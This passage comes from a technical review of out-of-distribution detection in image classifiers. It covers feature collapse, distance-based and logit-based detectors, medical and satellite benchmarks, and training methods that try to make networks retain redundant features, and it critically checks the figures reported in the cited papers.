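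Suppose the activations typically vary by 1 along a class direction and by 0.01 along a domain direction, and an unfamiliar image deviates by 0.1 along the domain direction. This adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared Euclidean distance, so a nearest-neighbour detector would probably miss the image. The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the typical variation in that direction, so the same deviation adds (0.1/0.01)² = 100 to the squared distance.

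Implementations often add a small constant to the variances for numerical stability, which limits this amplification. With a constant of 0.01, the contribution falls from 100 to about 1. Yang and colleagues prove that distance scores and logit scores both lose sensitivity if ID and OOD images match along the class directions and neither set varies much along the other directions.

The measurements suggest that the second condition holds only partly. In 38 of 40 training runs with ordinary cross-entropy, OOD images had more activity outside the class directions than ID images did. A detector that scales each direction by its usual variation can use this remaining signal.

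### Teacher-guided training

The 2026 paper tries to preserve the domain information during training, so that the finished system doesn't need a second network. A frozen DINOv2 acts as the teacher. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features, subtracts their average over the training set and removes the directions that separate the classes. The remainder reflects differences within a class, such as style or image quality. A small extra network, the head, then tries to predict this remainder from the activations of the classifier, or student. The loss is

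cross-entropy + λ × (1 − cos(prediction, remainder))

where the cosine is 1 if the prediction points in the same direction as the remainder, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. After training, the developers discard the teacher and the head.

Subtracting the average removes anything that is constant across the training set. The student therefore learns to represent differences among colon slides, rather than learning directly that an image is a colon slide. This helps only if the same activations also respond to images from elsewhere.

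On average over eight datasets, the method improved every detector tested on the ResNet-50. FPR@95 on other domains fell from 51.3% to 42.2% for softmax confidence and from 35.0% to 22.7% for the nearest-neighbour detector. The abstract gives a slightly larger improvement for nearest neighbour than the results table shows. For the Mahalanobis distance, the main table reports a fall from 25.6% to 13.9%, but the paper's per-dataset figures average 22.5% and 15.6%, which would make the improvement about 7 percentage points instead of 12.

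The next table gives those separate figures for the Mahalanobis distance, along with the effective rank.

| Dataset | Effective rank, ordinary training | Effective rank, with teacher | FPR@95, ordinary training | FPR@95, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 5.2 | 12.1 | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 5.3 | 9.9 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Clothing | 6.2 | 18.0 | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images | 8.1 | 15.9 | 13.7% | 1.8% |
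| Yoga poses | 4.5 | 47.0 | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Food | 65.3 | 117.1 | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Household waste | 79.0 | 64.9 | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 307.9 | 389.3 | 46.5% | 33.9% |

The four datasets at the top fit the theory well, since their effective rank roughly doubled or more and their errors fell sharply. But a tenfold rise in rank for yoga poses brought no improvement, and the paper's chart of rank gains against error reductions omits them. Low rank also doesn't explain why some datasets are harder than others. The representation of rocks had by far the highest effective rank and one of the highest error rates, while kidney tissue had a low rank and the lowest error rate. The rock classifier had only 1,245 training images and an accuracy of 67%, so it may have been too weak to provide useful activations.

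Detectors that use the output can also get worse. On clothing, the FPR@95 of softmax confidence rose from 19.7% to 53.7%. Classification accuracy improved on five datasets, barely changed on two and fell by 4.1 percentage points on yoga poses. When the student was also a DINOv2, the average for the Mahalanobis distance barely changed (22.3% to 21.5%), perhaps because the student started from the same weights as the teacher and had little to learn from it.

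The frozen teacher alone, with a Mahalanobis distance, has an FPR@95 of 1.1% on other domains, so the student recovers only part of the teacher's performance. On held-out classes, the student's FPR@95 was still 59.1% after guided training, and Yang and colleagues call this problem "largely unsolved".

### Medical images

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on classifiers trained on a single kind of medical image, either chest X-rays, photographs of the retina or slides of lymph nodes. For X-rays and retinas, many detectors rejected unrelated pictures adequately, which seems to conflict with the claim of catastrophic failure. But the researchers tuned each detector on a few sets of OOD images before testing it on others, so these detectors had more help than an ordinary softmax threshold has. On X-rays of four lung conditions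 absent from training, no method did significantly better than chance.

Five years later, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors in a larger test on three classifiers. The first classifies cells on tissue slides, the second identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third recognises Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. The table gives the AUROC for images from quite different medical settings, such as eye operations for the surgery classifier and heart scans for the brain classifier.

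| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgery videos | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations before the last layer | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers combined | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

This supports the view that the network's activations contain domain information that its output lacks. For the surgery videos, even the activations immediately before the last layer did not help, while earlier layers distinguished the images almost perfectly. However, the combined detector had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled OOD examples how to weight the layers.

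The combined detector also relied heavily on changes in equipment and image style. It separated tumour cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all changed, but did much worse on another tumour type from the same scanner and laboratory. Yang and colleagues found the same gap in performance between other domains and held-out classes.

An AUROC of 0.33 is worse than chance, so the surgery classifier's output did respond to the unfamiliar images, but in the wrong direction. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled an instrument from its own domain a "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments in operations on pigs. The activations for the robotic instruments were close to those for real graspers.

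The evidence on surgical smoke is less clear. The classifier trained only on frames without smoke, and Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that it barely encodes smoke because smoke often appears away from the instruments. But the energy score had an AUROC of 0.24 on frames with moderate smoke, also well below chance, so either the classifier's output responded to the smoke or the smoky frames showed a different mix of instruments.

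No single layer is best for detecting every change, so a developer who doesn't know what will change can't simply pick the right layer in advance. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) added artificial defects to medical images and found that the best layer depended on the type of defect. Separate detectors at different depths were more robust than a single detector. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that early layers worked best for tissue slides in networks pretrained on images and text.

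Broadly pretrained features can help detect inputs that are harder to recognize as out-of-distribution than unrelated pictures. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, combined typical image features of each known disease with features of its written description. Their method outperformed 40 other detectors on more than 14,700 slides from five sources.

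A detector with a good AUROC may still be too inaccurate to use. In the medical benchmarks, the Mahalanobis distance computed before the last layer averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on the harder OOD images, but its FPR@95 was 51%. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors by how many unfamiliar scans they catch while accepting 95% of familiar ones, and reports that this measure and AUROC can give sharply different results.

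### Satellite images

Training images can also all come from one region. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, trained a land-use classifier on satellite images of western Europe and tested whether its activations could be used to detect images from eastern Europe. Their method clusters the activations of training images and new, unlabelled images together. It provisionally labels new images as OOD if their cluster contains few training images, then trains a small classifier on these labels.

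The method had an AUROC of 0.89 for eastern Europe. Using a network trained to find buildings, it also perfectly separated floods in the American Midwest from floods in Nepal. Location didn't vary much in training and wasn't part of either task, so under complete collapse these results would have been possible only if the class features also changed. They may well have, since the landscape and the buildings differ between regions.

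Results for held-out land types ranged from 1.00 for seas and lakes to 0.56 for highways. Even with the true ID and OOD labels, the small classifier reached only 0.63 for highways, so the provisional labels were not the main problem. Its input activations probably contained little usable information for distinguishing highways from the familiar classes.

### Separate input checks in practice

Unrelated images sometimes reach medical systems. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, notes that pictures of the outside of the eye or chest X-rays can enter a system built for photographs of the retina. *Domain Feature Collapse* gives similar examples, such as mislabelled X-rays sent to a classifier of tissue slides. Neither paper reports how often this happens.

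VUNO's solution is a separate filter that doesn't use the diagnostic network. It computes 39 simple properties of the image, including how round the visible area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to a classifier made of decision trees. At the lowest resolution, it classified 99.9% of images correctly in an external test and took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. A ResNet-18 trained for the same task did about as well.

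So a system designed to detect a change of domain can do it easily. But VUNO trained the filter on tens of thousands of non-retinal images, and the external test used skin photographs and endoscopy images, which were also among the types used in training. The result doesn't show how the filter would handle a kind of image its developers hadn't anticipated.

*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes another two-stage input check, built into a clinical interface. It was right on 99 of 100 test images, and its only error was a false alarm on one of the 50 brain scans. The test was small and fairly easy, since the other 50 images were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which would be harder to tell from the images the system was built for.

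## Why do detectors succeed on many benchmarks, and do larger models close the gap?

Detectors that read only a classifier's output often do well on standard tests. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) reports that the softmax confidence of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.91 and handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.93. These results are consistent with the experiments on ignored features, because a detector is certain to fail only if the shift leaves every feature that the output uses unchanged. House numbers differ in almost every way from CIFAR-10 images such as pictures of horses.

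### Many classes require many features

The number of classes sets a minimum on what the output must encode. In MNIST-CIFAR, one yes-or-no feature is enough to determine the label. Distinguishing ten classes requires at least four such features, and distinguishing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet requires at least ten, because nine can distinguish only 512. The more features the output uses, the more likely a shift is to change one of them. But an ImageNet classifier can still ignore a feature that the others make redundant.

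Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tested how extra training classes affect detection in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They chose ten known classes and ten new ones from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network trained on the ten known classes detected the new ones with an AUROC of 0.757, using the maximum logit as its score. When they added the remaining 80 classes to the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.886. The detector still used only the logits of the ten known classes, so the improvement must have come from better features. The larger training set also had nine times as many images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

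### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize that the maximum logit works mainly by "detecting the absence of familiar features", not by detecting new ones. Suppose a picture of a dog activates ten features that each add 0.5 to the dog logit, for a total of 5. If a picture of an unfamiliar animal activates only six of them, its dog logit is 3, and the detector can flag it without encoding anything specific to the new animal.

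A similar pattern appeared in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for pictures from the other four classes.

To find out which features caused the drop in the logit, the researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each test photograph, leaving the background sharp. They counted a feature as object-related if blurring lowered its activation. They then examined 857 photographs of new kinds of object. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, weak activation of the object-related features that normally support the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, and all other object-related features together lowered it by 1.3. Across all 857, the features that normally support the predicted class accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

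The hypothesis is partly true by construction, since a feature the network doesn't encode can't contribute to a logit. However, new objects could have lowered the logit by activating features that count against the predicted class, and the measurements show this effect was small.

If detection depends on familiar features, hiding a familiar object should make it look new. In the same experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540 when the known objects were blurred. Dietterich and Guyer also point out that a new object can escape detection if a familiar one is beside it, because the familiar object keeps the logit high.

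Something similar happens in MNIST-CIFAR. If a network uses only the digit, a clear 0 supplies all the familiar features, whatever photograph appears with it. An image without a digit would probably produce lower logits. The network could therefore do well on a benchmark of unrelated pictures and still fail to detect that a truck had replaced an automobile.

Other research supports the role of familiarity. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found that a network trained on handwritten digits had more trouble detecting handwritten characters from other alphabets than detecting noise. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes that closely resemble known ones and so receive high confidence.

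Dietterich and Guyer expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses only the features relevant to its class. It did in their five tests, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 against 0.45 to 0.63. But this prediction has held up less well against a newer version of the distance, which first scales every image's activations to the same overall length. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that this version and a close variant gave the best FPR@95 for six of eight large classifiers. The scaling removes the overall strength of the activations, so weak activation can't be the only useful signal.

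### Adding a score for novel features

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to detect new features directly. Their anomaly score is

F + w × G

where F measures the lack of familiar features, G measures novelty and w sets their relative weight. F is the sum of the distances from the image's activations to those of the two nearest training images.

G uses a B-cos network, whose whole computation for any one input reduces to multiplying that input by a single set of weights. Training pushes these weights to align with the parts of the input that the network uses. G is one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, so it is close to 0 when they align and larger when much of the input plays no part in the computation. G uses pixels to detect small defects and the network's internal activations to detect new kinds of object.

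Adding G reduced missed anomalies by about 40% on three benchmarks, though this comparison used the best possible threshold for each class, which a user wouldn't know. The paper claims an average AUROC gain of more than 2.5 percentage points over the best earlier method, but its results on eight datasets average 94.6%, compared with 93.9% for that method, a gain of only 0.7 points.

The method probably wouldn't solve the problem in MNIST-CIFAR. If the network ignores photographs, the photograph also goes unexplained in every training image, so replacing an automobile with a truck would leave about as much of the image unexplained as before.

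### Splitting a detector's errors by cause

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is mistaken, even though some of its results are good. Distance scores test whether an input's activations are unusual, and logit scores test whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

One test used an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the activations of both ID and OOD images, to measure how much error comes from missing information. An ordinary detector never sees the OOD images, so the oracle has an advantage, and any error the oracle still makes suggests that the activations don't separate the two groups. A second test recalculated the Mahalanobis distance using only the principal directions of the activations that worked best for the particular OOD set, which also requires knowing the OOD images.

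Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the version with the best directions has 0.88 and the oracle has 0.94. The total error of 0.25 then splits into three parts:

- indistinguishable features: 1 − 0.94 = 0.06
- irrelevant features: 0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13
- the rest: 0.94 − 0.88 = 0.06

Li and colleagues did this for two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Choosing the best directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Much of the error therefore arose because the distance gave weight to directions that were useless for the task, even though the activations contained the information needed.

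A developer can't simply choose those directions in advance. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, made the detector worse at recognising textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals.

The oracle's error is irreducible only for linear detectors, although Li and colleagues call it irreducible for any detector that uses the activations. In the two-activation network for MNIST-CIFAR described earlier, matching images have activations near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and mismatched ones have activations near (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Any weighted sum of the two activations is spread evenly around zero for both groups, so a linear oracle would have an AUROC of 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance, which isn't linear, separates the two groups almost perfectly. Less of the error might therefore be due to missing information than a linear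 oracle suggests.

The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks described earlier is the clearest example of missing features. Its activations gave an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that tells cats from dogs. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

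### Errors with other causes

Some detection errors occur even though the network encodes all the necessary features. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class. If a picture contains both a desk and a keyboard, a good classifier might give each a probability of 50%, and a detector based on confidence would then treat an ordinary image as suspicious. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated such images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. More features wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty about the label is justified.

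Detectors make the opposite error when an unfamiliar image strongly activates familiar features. Logit scores were no better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures, perhaps because stripes are typical of some ImageNet classes, such as zebras.

Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD sets, the average FPR@95 (the share of OOD images that the detector accepts) was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for the other logit scores. These averages include errors from all the causes above, so they don't show how often a missing feature was responsible.

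The same problem appeared in text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a similar dataset built from image captions, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96%, no better than chance. This may not be a failure, because the captions use the same three labels and a good classifier should handle them. In the other dataset, the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so BART's labels don't apply. The FPR@95 for that dataset is 83% to 88% in the results table but above 92% in the paper's text.

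### Training on examples of outliers

Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training data and teaches the network to be uncertain about them. The loss is

cross-entropy on ID images + α × cross-entropy on outliers

where the target for an outlier gives every class the same probability. This can make a redundant or previously useless feature worth learning if it separates the outliers from the ID images.

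Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α set to 0.5. Detection improved for most sets of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which differed greatly from the training outliers. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, such as blur or a different image source. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on many unfamiliar images may also make it less accurate on images it should be able to classify.

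Developers can instead add an "other" class to the labels. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to this class but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. So the extra class works if developers can anticipate what inputs the network will receive in use.

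Combining existing scores doesn't reliably help either. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence improved texture detection for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Bayesian uncertainty

A Bayesian classifier combines the predictions of many possible settings of its weights, counting each in proportion to how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Disagreement among these predictions is called epistemic uncertainty, and many researchers use it to detect OOD inputs. An ensemble of separately trained networks roughly approximates a Bayesian classifier.

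Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data grows, although OOD inputs don't become less common. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed activations. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary last layer. But a Bayesian last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers don't encode, so the experiment doesn't cover networks that differ in their features.

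The argument also has a gap when features are redundant. Suppose a Bayesian model for MNIST-CIFAR starts with equal probability on two rules, one that uses the digit and one that uses the vehicle. Both fit every training image perfectly, so more training data never makes one more probable than the other. For a 0 with a truck, the rules predict different labels, and the model's confidence drops to 50%, which would be a useful warning.

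If the model initially weights the digit rule 99 to 1 over the alternative, its confidence would be 99%, so the warning would be much weaker. Ordinary ensembles seem to resemble this case, since Shah and colleagues found that ensembles remained invariant to the complex features. Dietterich and Guyer expect ensembles to bring little improvement unless their members learn different representations.

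### Generative models

Earlier researchers had found that generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs without labels, can assign higher probability densities, p(x), to OOD images than to training images. A detector that flags inputs with low p(x) can therefore miss OOD images.

Li and colleagues argue that a detector should instead use the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), which measures how much more likely the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. In their example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses a perfect model of the ID values flags large values in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that uses the ratio flags only large positive values and reaches 0.92, because large negative values are almost always ID.

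This conflict also appeared with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a simple density model to a ResNet-50's activations and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they made the fit worse. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did very badly at detecting textures, partly because it could reconstruct them well without having trained on them.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures to errors in the learned densities. It also proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about the OOD data. Neither explanation involves a network that ignores features because they are redundant for predicting a label, since these generative models don't use labels.

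The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a text detector that comes closer to calculating a ratio. It compares a text's likelihood under a pretrained language model with its likelihood under a version of that model fine-tuned on ID text. The pretrained model represents text in general, which is a reasonable stand-in for OOD text if that text could be about anything.

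### Detectors inspired by neural collapse

If a classifier keeps training after it fits all its training data, its last-layer activations often approach a simple pattern called neural collapse. Images of the same class end up with almost the same activations. The class averages, measured from the overall average, spread out at equal angles and line up with the last-layer weights for their classes.

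Complete collapse would leave no information about differences within a class on the training images. Unfamiliar images need not fit the pattern, though, and Liu and Qin use this to detect them. Their score is

cos(w, h − μ) × |w| + α × |h|₁

where h is the list of activations, μ is its average over the training set and w is the list of weights for the predicted class. The first term is high if the activations point in the direction typical of that class. The second adds up the sizes of the activations, so a low value indicates that few familiar features are active.

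The table compares this score with three others. The Scale detector rescales the activations before calculating the energy. SSB-hard contains new classes similar to those of ImageNet, while the iNaturalist images are easier to distinguish.

| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 tests | AUROC, ImageNet tests | FPR@95, SSB-hard | FPR@95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.816 | 74% | 43% |
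| Nearest neighbour | 0.922 | 0.826 | 83% | 41% |
| Scale | 0.860 | 0.903 | 68% | 10% |
| Liu and Qin | 0.905 | 0.886 | 73% | 14% |

Liu and Qin's score does well on both sets of tests and is about as fast to compute as softmax confidence. But it barely improves on softmax confidence on SSB-hard, where the new classes share many features with the known ones.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference on ImageNet in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. They changed the training loss to account for how far each image's activations lie from the decision boundaries. With softmax confidence as the score, the FPR@95 fell from 51.5% to 27.7% on dissimilar images, but only from 65.7% to 64.5% on similar ones. On CIFAR-10, however, their method reduced the FPR@95 on similar images from 48.2% to 26.5%.

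Liang and colleagues score each image by the average gap between its largest logit and the others, and report better results than earlier scores on several benchmarks. They improved the score by leaving out the smallest logits, which hardly differ between ID and OOD images. They also prove that their score is at least as good as the softmax probability, but only if the softmax first divides the logits by more than 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet, that means dividing by more than 1,998, which would make all the probabilities almost equal, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

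These improvements show that better use of the available activations and logits can reduce errors, but the activations and logits may still lack some of the necessary information.

A flawed benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data in its OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle that knows the OOD data, and it describes its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues.

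### Larger models and recent benchmarks

Larger models with broader pretraining detect unfamiliar images better. In tests by Li and colleagues, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD of 83% with a ResNet-18 and 56% with ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 model. On textures, the rates were 71% and 48%. But even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle.

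Pretraining may improve results partly because the model has already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 classifiers and found that those pretrained on this collection did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others with similar accuracy. The test no longer measures how such a model handles new classes, though the model may still be useful in practice.

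Fi-ImageNet-1k, a benchmark from a September 2026 paper by Rozumnyi and colleagues, takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. The researchers examined photographs that earlier reviewers had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 whose true class they could identify with confidence. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that was labelled "electric ray". These images went through the same selection process as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on differences in style between collections.

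They tested eight large classifiers with 21 detectors each. For EVA02-L, which has 305 million parameters, the best detector on each of 14 older OOD sets had an FPR@95 between 1.2% and 48.2%. On the new images, the lowest FPR@95 for EVA02-L was 65.0%. DINOv3-7B, with 22 times as many parameters, reached 64.4%, a difference well within the margin of error for 655 images. This comparison gives no sign that size alone solves the problem, though it is not a clean test of size because the models also differ in their training.

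These images are unusually difficult. People originally accepted all of them as examples of a known class, and 55% show a close relative of that class, such as a different breed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often detectors fail in ordinary use. Other new benchmarks cover different settings. For example, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on a simulated lunar lander and found corrupted observations easy to detect.

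Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models trained on images and text, which classify an image by comparing it with class names. A detector for such a model can add names of things outside the known classes and score the image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the known names. If an image of a Denison barb has a similarity of 3 to the known names and 9 to the added ones, its score is 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25, so the detector flags it.

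The choice of added names made a large difference. For SigLIP 2, the best of these models, the FPR@95 was 71.8% with logit scores alone. It fell to 51.3% when a language model suggested close relatives of each known class, and to 6.0% when the researchers supplied the true names of the new classes. The model therefore encoded nearly all the differences needed to detect the new classes, but the detector couldn't select the relevant ones without the true names. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with irrelevant features. However, SigLIP 2 learned from a wide range of captioned pictures, so a classifier trained only on ImageNet's labels may not encode the same differences.

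## Can training be changed so that the network keeps more features?

Broad pretraining can give a network features that it would not learn from its final task. Researchers have also tried changing how the network trains so that it learns more features from the same data.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Two standard remedies fail on planted features. The first is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues compared a dataset that meets this condition with one that doesn't.

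In the first dataset, every coordinate was a 5-slab, so all the features were equally simple. The training set was small, and a single network reached only about 75% accuracy on test data. Networks that started from different random weights relied on different slabs. Averaging five networks raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and averaging ten raised it by about 20.

The second dataset was noisy LMS-7 with the linear coordinate made uninformative for half of the examples instead of a tenth. A classifier that uses only this coordinate can't exceed 75% accuracy. Every network relied on it and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, although each 7-slab coordinate predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture,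 rather than by learning complex ones such as shape.

The second remedy is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a nearby one chosen to raise the loss. A boundary that uses many features lies further from the examples than a boundary that uses one, so this training should encourage a network to use more features.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, with wider gaps between the classes in the 7-slabs. A network that used only the 5-slabs could withstand changes of up to 0.30, while one that used all 20 features could withstand 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand changes of up to 0.25. Shuffling the 7-slabs had no effect on their accuracy, which shows that they used only the 5-slabs. When the changes used in training reached 0.30, training failed and accuracy dropped to 50%, and the networks did not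 start using the 7-slabs.

On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs, but the table supporting this claim seems to be mislabeled. It gives accuracies near 50% for shuffled photographs, which would mean that the networks depended on them. The figures make sense if the digits were shuffled instead. In that case, they confirm that the networks relied on the digits but don't rule out a weak response to the photographs.

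### Training a second network on what the first left unused

If separately trained networks all learn the same feature, a developer can remove that feature before training the next one. Morwani and colleagues call their version of this OrthoP:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer.
2. Find the few input directions to which its first layer responds most strongly.
3. Remove these directions from every input, and train a second network on what remains.
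4. Average the logits of the two networks.

For example, if the strongest direction is the first coordinate, the input (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) becomes (0, −0.3, 0.5). Morwani and colleagues prove that, for the idealised datasets in their theorem on projections, the first network depends only on the linear coordinate and the second only on the other coordinates.

They tested OrthoP on the activations of a pretrained ResNet-50 instead of raw pixels. When two networks were trained independently, their logits for images of the same class had a correlation above 99%. With OrthoP, the correlation fell to 79% on MNIST-CIFAR and to between 91% and 94% on three sets of photographs. The two networks still made many of the same mistakes. On the bird task, 85% of the mistakes made by the more accurate network were also made by the other, compared with 97% for independently trained networks.

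The averaged networks also performed better when the researchers added random noise to the activations. This is a mild test, because noise disturbs every direction a little, whereas the shifts that matter here change one feature completely and leave the others unchanged.

### Blocking directions round after round

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by David Yunis, extends this idea by blocking directions in every layer except the last and repeating the process for up to 50 rounds.

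Yunis first reproduced the original result on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer fully connected network. He tested it by replacing one half of each image with the same half of an image from the other class and keeping the original label. The network got almost every image wrong when the digit was swapped, and swapping the vehicle did not affect its predictions, as expected if it relied only on the digit.

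Every weight matrix has singular directions, which can be sorted by how strongly the layer responds to them. At the end of each round, the method records the three strongest input directions of each matrix and adds them to a list. It then starts again from new random weights. If the columns of a matrix V hold the listed directions, the method replaces each gradient G with

G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the update that would make the layer respond to a listed direction. The method applies the same projection to the weights themselves. In a layer with 256 inputs, 50 rounds block 150 directions, so the process can't continue indefinitely.

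Training error stayed close to zero in every round. At first, each new network still relied on the digits, using finer curves in them. After enough rounds, blocking directions had removed so much information about the digits that the networks began to use the photographs. These late networks relied more on the vehicle than on the digit, since swapping the vehicles caused errors of more than 70%, while the error from swapping the digits fell below 50%.

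Error on ordinary validation images rose as the networks came to depend on the photographs, which are harder to classify. (According to one figure caption, error fell, but the text of the thesis and its explanation both indicate a rise.) The late networks also mostly exchanged one feature for the other instead of combining them. A user who wanted both features would have to keep early and late networks and compare their answers, and the late networks' mistakes would cause some false alarms.

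Yunis also tested whether a linear classifier could tell automobiles from trucks using the combined middle-layer activations of five networks. Its accuracy was 65.1% for early networks and 69.3% for late ones. The accuracy for late networks varied by 3.9 percentage points, almost as much as the gain of 4.2, so the swapping test is much better evidence that the networks had changed.

Two variations did not work. In one, Yunis treated the weights of each layer as one long list of numbers and made the updates orthogonal to earlier lists. The networks learned nothing new, probably because two lists that long are nearly orthogonal anyway. In the other, he trained successive networks with the Muon optimiser, but they still did not use the photographs.

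### Larger networks and language models

The blocking method stopped helping when Yunis moved to larger image networks. He trained sets of ten ResNet-18s on small images from ten ImageNet classes, then fitted a linear classifier to their combined activations to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For comparison, he trained one network four times as wide.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
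| One wide network | 25.1% |
| Ten networks trained separately | 29.8% |
| Ten networks, with earlier directions blocked | 30.4% |
| Ten networks, with a penalty on similarity | 35.7% |

Networks trained with blocked directions were about as similar to one another as networks trained separately. Yunis suspects that they learned the same features in a different arrangement. For example, one network might encode colour in its first unit, and the next network might encode it in its second. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the feature is the same, and the following layer can easily adapt.

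The penalty in the last row avoids this problem by comparing how two networks arrange the same images. Each network assigns every pair of images a similarity, based on how well their activations line up. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the two networks' tables of similarities, after centring the activations, so rearranging the units has no effect on it. While training a new network, the method picks a random earlier one for each batch and adds

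γ × CKA(new network, earlier network)

to the loss. A weight γ of 10 worked best.

The substantial gain of about 6 percentage points over separate training means that the ten networks together encoded more information useful for a new task. The experiment did not test whether any single network kept a feature that was redundant in training, or whether the extra features helped detect OOD inputs.

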